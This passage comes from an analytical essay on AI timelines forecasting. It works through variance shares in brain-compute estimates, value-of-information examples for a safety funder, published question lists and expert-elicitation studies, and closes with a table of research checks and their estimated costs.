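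- synapses, one order of magnitude: 1² ÷ 12 = 1/12
- firing rate, one order of magnitude: 1² ÷ 12 = 1/12
- FLOP per spike through synapse, two orders of magnitude: 2² ÷ 12 = 4/12
- total: 6/12

The synapse count and the firing rate each account for a sixth of the variance, and FLOP per spike accounts for the other two-thirds. The standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error, is 0.71 orders of magnitude. Settling the firing rate completely would reduce it by 9%, to 0.65, while settling FLOP per spike would reduce it by 42%, to 0.41.

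Settling the firing rate would cut the standard deviation by only 9%, even though it accounts for a quarter of the baseline's full range. Independent errors partly cancel, so removing one of the smaller ones helps less than its width suggests. Even partial progress on a wide range helps more. Narrowing FLOP per spike from two orders of magnitude to one would cut the standard deviation by 29%, compared with 18% for settling both the synapse count and the firing rate.

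The order in which researchers answer these questions also matters. Settling the firing rate would remove 29% of the remaining spread if they had already settled FLOP per spike, but 9% if they had not.

The brain's energy limits may also make the synapse count and the firing rate negatively correlated. If the correlation were −0.5, the two together would add 1/12 to the variance instead of 2/12, and FLOP per spike would account for four-fifths of the total.

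A different forecasting method can reverse the ranking. The table shows the same calculation with the newer ranges for synapses and firing rates, with AI Impacts' 2015 ranges for TEPS, and with the biological anchors model. In that model, each order of magnitude in the brain estimate adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to training compute, and the horizon length can vary by nine orders of magnitude.

| Share of the variance | Baseline | Newer ranges | TEPS | Biological anchors |
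|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 17% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Firing rate | 17% | 19% | 96% | 3% |
| FLOP per spike | 67% | 76% | not used | 13% |
| Horizon length | not used | not used | not used | 81% |
| Reduction in spread from settling the firing rate | 9% | 10% | 81% | 2% |

The last column covers only the anchors that use a horizon and treats all horizons from one second to 10⁹ seconds as equally likely. It still shows how much the choice of model matters, because the same month or two of work on firing rates removes most of the spread for a forecaster who uses TEPS and almost none for one who uses biological anchors.

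TEPS gives a narrower range largely because it leaves out the unanswered question of what each spike computes, so this is not a reason to prefer TEPS.

### Answers that change a decision

A narrower forecast helps a decision-maker only if it might change their choice. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning an answer instead of before.

Suppose a funder wants to make advanced AI safer and has two plans. Plan A spends the money now on research that is ready to start. Plan B spends it over a decade on training new researchers. The funder thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced AI arrives early.

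| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 2 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 |
| Plan B | 4 | 7 | 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.8 |

Without further research, the funder should choose B, which has an expected payoff of 5.8. A funder who knew in advance whether AI would be early or late would choose A if early and B if late, for an expected payoff of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 7 = 8.2. Perfect information is therefore worth 8.2 − 5.8 = 2.4 to this funder, and no study of timelines can be worth more.

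Actual studies only shift the probability of early AI. The funder should switch from plan B to plan A when that probability exceeds 5/11, or about 45.5%, where the two plans have the same expected value. Suppose a study is equally likely to move the probability to 30% or 50%. At 30%, the funder keeps plan B and gains nothing from the study. At 50%, plan A has an expected value of 6.0 and plan B has 5.5, so switching gains 0.5. Since that happens half the time, the study is worth 0.25.

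A check that moves the chance to 35% or 45% is worth nothing, because B is the better plan either way. It would still be worth nothing if it took five minutes. (In both examples the possible results average 40%. If they averaged anything else, the funder should already have changed the estimate.)

For the brain calculation, suppose that the funder's date for AI follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, mostly because of doubts about software. Suppose also that this date moves as much as the hardware date does, and that hardware prices fall tenfold every 5.8 years. Learning whether the firing rate is in the upper or lower half of its range then moves the date by about a year and a half. The chance of early AI becomes 34% or 46%, which only just crosses the line, so the check is worth about 0.01. Learning the same about FLOP per spike moves the date by nearly three years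 and the chance to 28.5% or 51.5%. That check is worth about 0.33, some thirty times as much, although the range is only twice as wide. The exact ratio depends on where the line is, but small shifts rarely cross it wherever it is.

Whether a check is cheap also depends on the stakes. The check worth 0.25 points justifies $2,500 of research if each point of payoff is worth $10,000, and $250,000 if each point is worth $1 million.

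The payoffs deserve as much scrutiny as the probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, separates the chance of each timeline from "leverage", the impact a given strategy would have if that timeline came true. In the example, raising plan A's payoff under early AI from 10 to 12 makes A the better choice even if the probability stays at 40%. A funder that unsure about the payoffs might learn more from studying what the money can buy than from any forecast.

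### What better timelines are worth to a funder

Most funders decide how much to spend each year and can adjust the amount gradually, rather than choosing between two fixed plans. Tristan Cook modelled this choice in *How important are accurate AI timelines*, which builds on an earlier tool for scheduling spending on AI safety. The funder in his model is unsure whether timelines are short (median 2027) or medium (median 2039). For each, the model finds the best spending schedule and the resulting probability that AI goes well, with later success discounted.

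| What is true | Score with the wrong schedule | Score with the right schedule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Medium timelines | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary gives gains of 40% and 20% for moving from near certainty in the wrong model to near certainty in the right one. It attaches the larger gain to discovering that timelines are short, which conflicts with his own worked example. The example is probably right, because it fits his conclusion that people who are mistakenly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, since they spend money early that could have grown.

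A second version of the model replaces money with a community's capacity, which people can build up through training and hiring or use up on immediate work. In this version, the gains are 18% and 45%.

Small changes in the funder's confidence in short timelines hardly matter in either version. The gain is close to zero for changes of less than ten percentage points, and Cook finds very little gain even in a move from 40% to 60%. The reason differs from the one in the two-plan example. A schedule can always change a little, but a small mistake near the best schedule loses very little value. The loss grows roughly with the square of the mistake, so a shift in confidence half as large is worth about a quarter as much.

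Cook's result depends on guesses about how hard the safety problem is and how quickly extra spending loses its effect. He is less confident in it than in the underlying spending results, which come from Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3%. If they were right, funders should have spent more whether AI was coming in 2027 or 2039, and a better forecast would have changed only how much more.

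### Asking experts what to ask

Forecasters without a quantitative model can ask other people which questions matter. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. Fifteen of the 32 experts they invited took part. The experts suggested questions and methods, the organisers merged duplicates, and twelve of the experts then scored each remaining item from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

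| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can forecasters best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| How can forecasts inform decision-makers? | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which indicators, such as computing power or investment, are most useful? | 4.10 | 3.89 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| What are the implications of timelines? | 3.68 | 3.14 |
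| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

None of the experts' questions mentions the brain. The question about timelines scored below average on both scales, but only eight people rated its importance and their scores varied a lot. Its average importance score is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, twice its distance from the overall average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn against dismissing low-scoring questions, because at least one expert considered each question on the list among the most important.

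The separate feasibility score helps most in choosing a first project. Long-term forecasting had above-average importance but very low feasibility, which a single combined score would have hidden. Among the methods, combining statistics with judgement scored highest for importance, at 4.52. Extrapolating trends scored well on both scales, with 4.07 for importance and 4.40 for feasibility.

In 2023, David Mathers, Gavin Leech, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere published a longer and less formal list, *AI safety forecasting questions*, on Sempere's site, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They gave each question one to three stars for importance and labelled the three-star questions by the kind of work required, such as a rough estimate, a research project, data gathering or a forecasting tournament. They gave three stars to the question of how much computing speed per dollar NVIDIA's most advanced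 chip would offer in 2025. Of the fourteen numbers they took from Cotra's biological anchors model, twelve received one star and two received two stars.

Those low ratings may reflect the model's documentation as much as its numbers. According to a note in the list, one contributor could not easily find out what the parameters were and doubted that other forecasters could without a lot of work.

Sevilla, Ho and Heim of Epoch AI wrote *AI Forecasting Research Ideas*, a list of projects for students and interns, in a personal capacity. They describe the list as the product of quick brainstorming, and they grade each project as easy, medium or hard but do not estimate its value. Several of the projects concern hardware. They rate as easy a study of how the speed and price of computer memory have changed, which would help clarify whether a brain simulation could use its hardware's arithmetic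 capacity. They rate as hard the question of whether chips would get cheaper if they stopped getting faster. Prices could fall if manufacturers had longer to recover the cost of each design, and forecasts that extrapolate performance per dollar could miss that drop.

### Measuring how much an answer would change a mind

All these lists rely on someone's judgment of what is important. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure importance. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would significantly change that person's answer, then turned the events into 75 questions with precise conditions.

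Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their forecast of extinction if it did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how much each question would change a forecast on average. A question scores low if the event would change a forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if the event is likely but would change the forecast little.

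The comparison used the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two popular forecasting platforms. Nine of the thirteen interview questions compared with them scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from interviews were nine times as informative on average. Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

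Even the best question, which asked about large-scale deaths caused by AI followed by an ineffective response, scored only 6.34% of the maximum possible. The best platform question scored 0.28%. The institute later put four of the most informative questions on a public forecasting site, where anyone can estimate the risk with and without each event (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

These scores concern extinction, so they do not show which facts about brains or chips would most change a forecast date. The procedure would work for that too, with "affordable brain-equivalent hardware by 2035" as the final question. But it took more than twenty interviews and 75 carefully worded questions, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview. The study also had few participants, and nearly all the experts were worried about AI while the superforecasters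 were sceptical. Finally, the scores measure changes in belief, and as the two-plan example shows, a belief can change by several percentage points without affecting what anyone should do.

A similar method that takes less work is to start from someone else's model. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* points out that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one. A forecaster can keep another person's breakdown of the problem, put in different probabilities and see what changes. Hobbhahn did much the same when he reran Cotra's model with his own parameters. Two people who disagree about hardware dates could use the baseline multiplication to quickly find which input was responsible.

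### The pull of easy questions

Listing easy questions can lead people to work on them just because they are easy. Rental prices for chips are easy to collect, and an analyst can spend a week refining them while the uncertainty about FLOP per spike remains a hundred times as large as the uncertainty about prices. The platform questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison suggest that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is.

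Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, describes how forecasting sites encourage forecasters to choose easy questions. Questions need clear answers, forecasters are volunteers or badly paid, and some scoring systems reward forecasting on many questions over studying one closely. His examples include how many papers about language processing will appear by 2030 and how fast the best graphics processors will be for their price. Neither question is closely connected to a decision that somebody has to make soon. He would prefer questions such as whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, though he admits that these might be worse as forecasting questions.

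An easy question can also be less precise than it looks. Sempere notes that the AI company Inflection raised money from NVIDIA and Microsoft and paid them for chips and data centres, which makes it hard to say what its computing really cost. His group's three-star question about NVIDIA's chips is similarly imprecise, because the list counts an operation on two 8-bit numbers the same as one on two 64-bit numbers. A manufacturer could raise the answer just by using shorter numbers.

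If two checks are equally likely to change a decision, the one that takes less work should still come first, but it is a mistake to rank checks by effort before estimating their effect. Quick checks have found errors that mattered, such as the use of two different sizes for the cortex in a single formula. A quick check can also make a slow one unnecessary by showing that it would not change the answer. Working out the variance shares takes ten minutes, and is enough to stop someone from spending months on synapse counts in the hope of narrowing a biological anchors forecast.

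### When the calculation may be the wrong one

A variance calculation covers only the uncertainty the forecaster has put into it, and evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis nobody has thought of. Sempere suspects that in AI the true hypothesis is often missing from the set people consider, and gives the general failure to foresee the rise of large language models as an example.

Doubts of this kind can easily outweigh doubts about parameters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hardware date has nothing to do with when AI arrives, and that in this case the date has a standard deviation of 20 years around the same average. With prices falling tenfold every 5.8 years, the baseline's own standard deviation is about 4.1 years. The combined variance is:

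- before: 0.7 × 4.1² + 0.3 × 20² ≈ 132, a standard deviation of 11.5 years
- after settling FLOP per spike: 0.7 × 2.4² + 0.3 × 20² ≈ 124, a standard deviation of 11.1 years

An answer that would reduce the spread by 42% within the model reduces it by only 3% overall. The 30% and the 20 years are made up for illustration, but more modest numbers would give a similar result. The star ratings in the 2023 list are consistent with this. The only two of Cotra's parameters with two stars were the probabilities, for 2025 and for 2100, that training a transformative model takes more computation than any of her anchors allows.

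However, the largest doubt is not necessarily the best one to work on. If no available study could change the 30%, studying it has no value, and a forecaster might as well improve the parameters. Sempere does not conclude that people should give up on probabilities. He thinks alternatives such as scenario planning could be worse, because they may assume even more strongly that the planner knows what shape events will take.

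Some structural doubts can be checked with little work, and these checks look like the most neglected projects on the lists. AI Impacts allowed 30 hours for comparing general models of hardware and software. Sevilla and colleagues propose listing past paradigm changes in different areas of AI, which would give a rough base rate for future ones. They rate this project as medium difficulty and a re-examination of the evolution anchor as hard. That anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment that animals evolved in. It may also be biased, because anyone making the estimate must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

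### Questions, checks and costs

| Question | Current range | Check | Cost (author's estimate unless marked) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do cortical neurons fire? | 0.3 to 3 Hz | Count all spikes in public recordings, including those that software cannot assign to a neuron | Reanalysis: one to two months | Open; human data are scarce |
| How many synapses does the brain have? | 1.5 to 5 × 10¹⁴ | Exclude white matter from the 2024 sample | Desk check: a few days | Open |
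| | | Sample more brains and more regions | New experiment: years | Open |
| Do busier neurons have more synapses? | Probably a correction of less than half | Compare activity with wiring in the MICrONS mouse data | Reanalysis: one to two months | Partly checked, by cell type only |
| How much computation does each spike stand for? | 1 to 100 FLOP, possibly over 1,000 | Train small networks to imitate neurons at several levels of accuracy | Reanalysis: weeks to months | Partly done; one high estimate fell about 1,200-fold |
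| | | Record a living neuron's inputs and output during a task | New experiment: years | Not yet possible |
| How much computation does the retina's work take? | 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Train small networks with memory on existing recordings | Reanalysis: weeks | Open |
| What share of the brain's neurons is in the visual cortex? | 1% to 10% | Use published cell counts | Desk check: a few days | Open; 10% looks too high |
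| What does it cost to deliver spikes at the brain's rate? | $720 to $26,000 an hour, judging from TEPS | Run a spiking network on rented chips | Reanalysis: a few weeks | Open |
| What does computing cost now? | $2.74 to $3.92 an hour for an H100 | Fix a definition and collect prices | Desk check: an afternoon | Mostly settled, but changes monthly |
| How fast will the price fall? | Tenfold in 4.5 to 7.5 years on recent data | Interview hardware experts and read industry reports | Desk check: one to two weeks | Open; later decades are guesswork |
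| How much progress comes from software? | A third to a half in six older fields | Interview AI researchers | Desk check: 20 hours (AI Impacts) | Open |
| | | Run old and new programs on old and new hardware | Reanalysis: 80 to 2,000 hours (AI Impacts) | Done for SAT solving and chess; open for large models |
| How long a task must a model train on? | 1 second to 10⁹ seconds | Train models on short tasks and test them on long ones | New experiment: months to years | Open |
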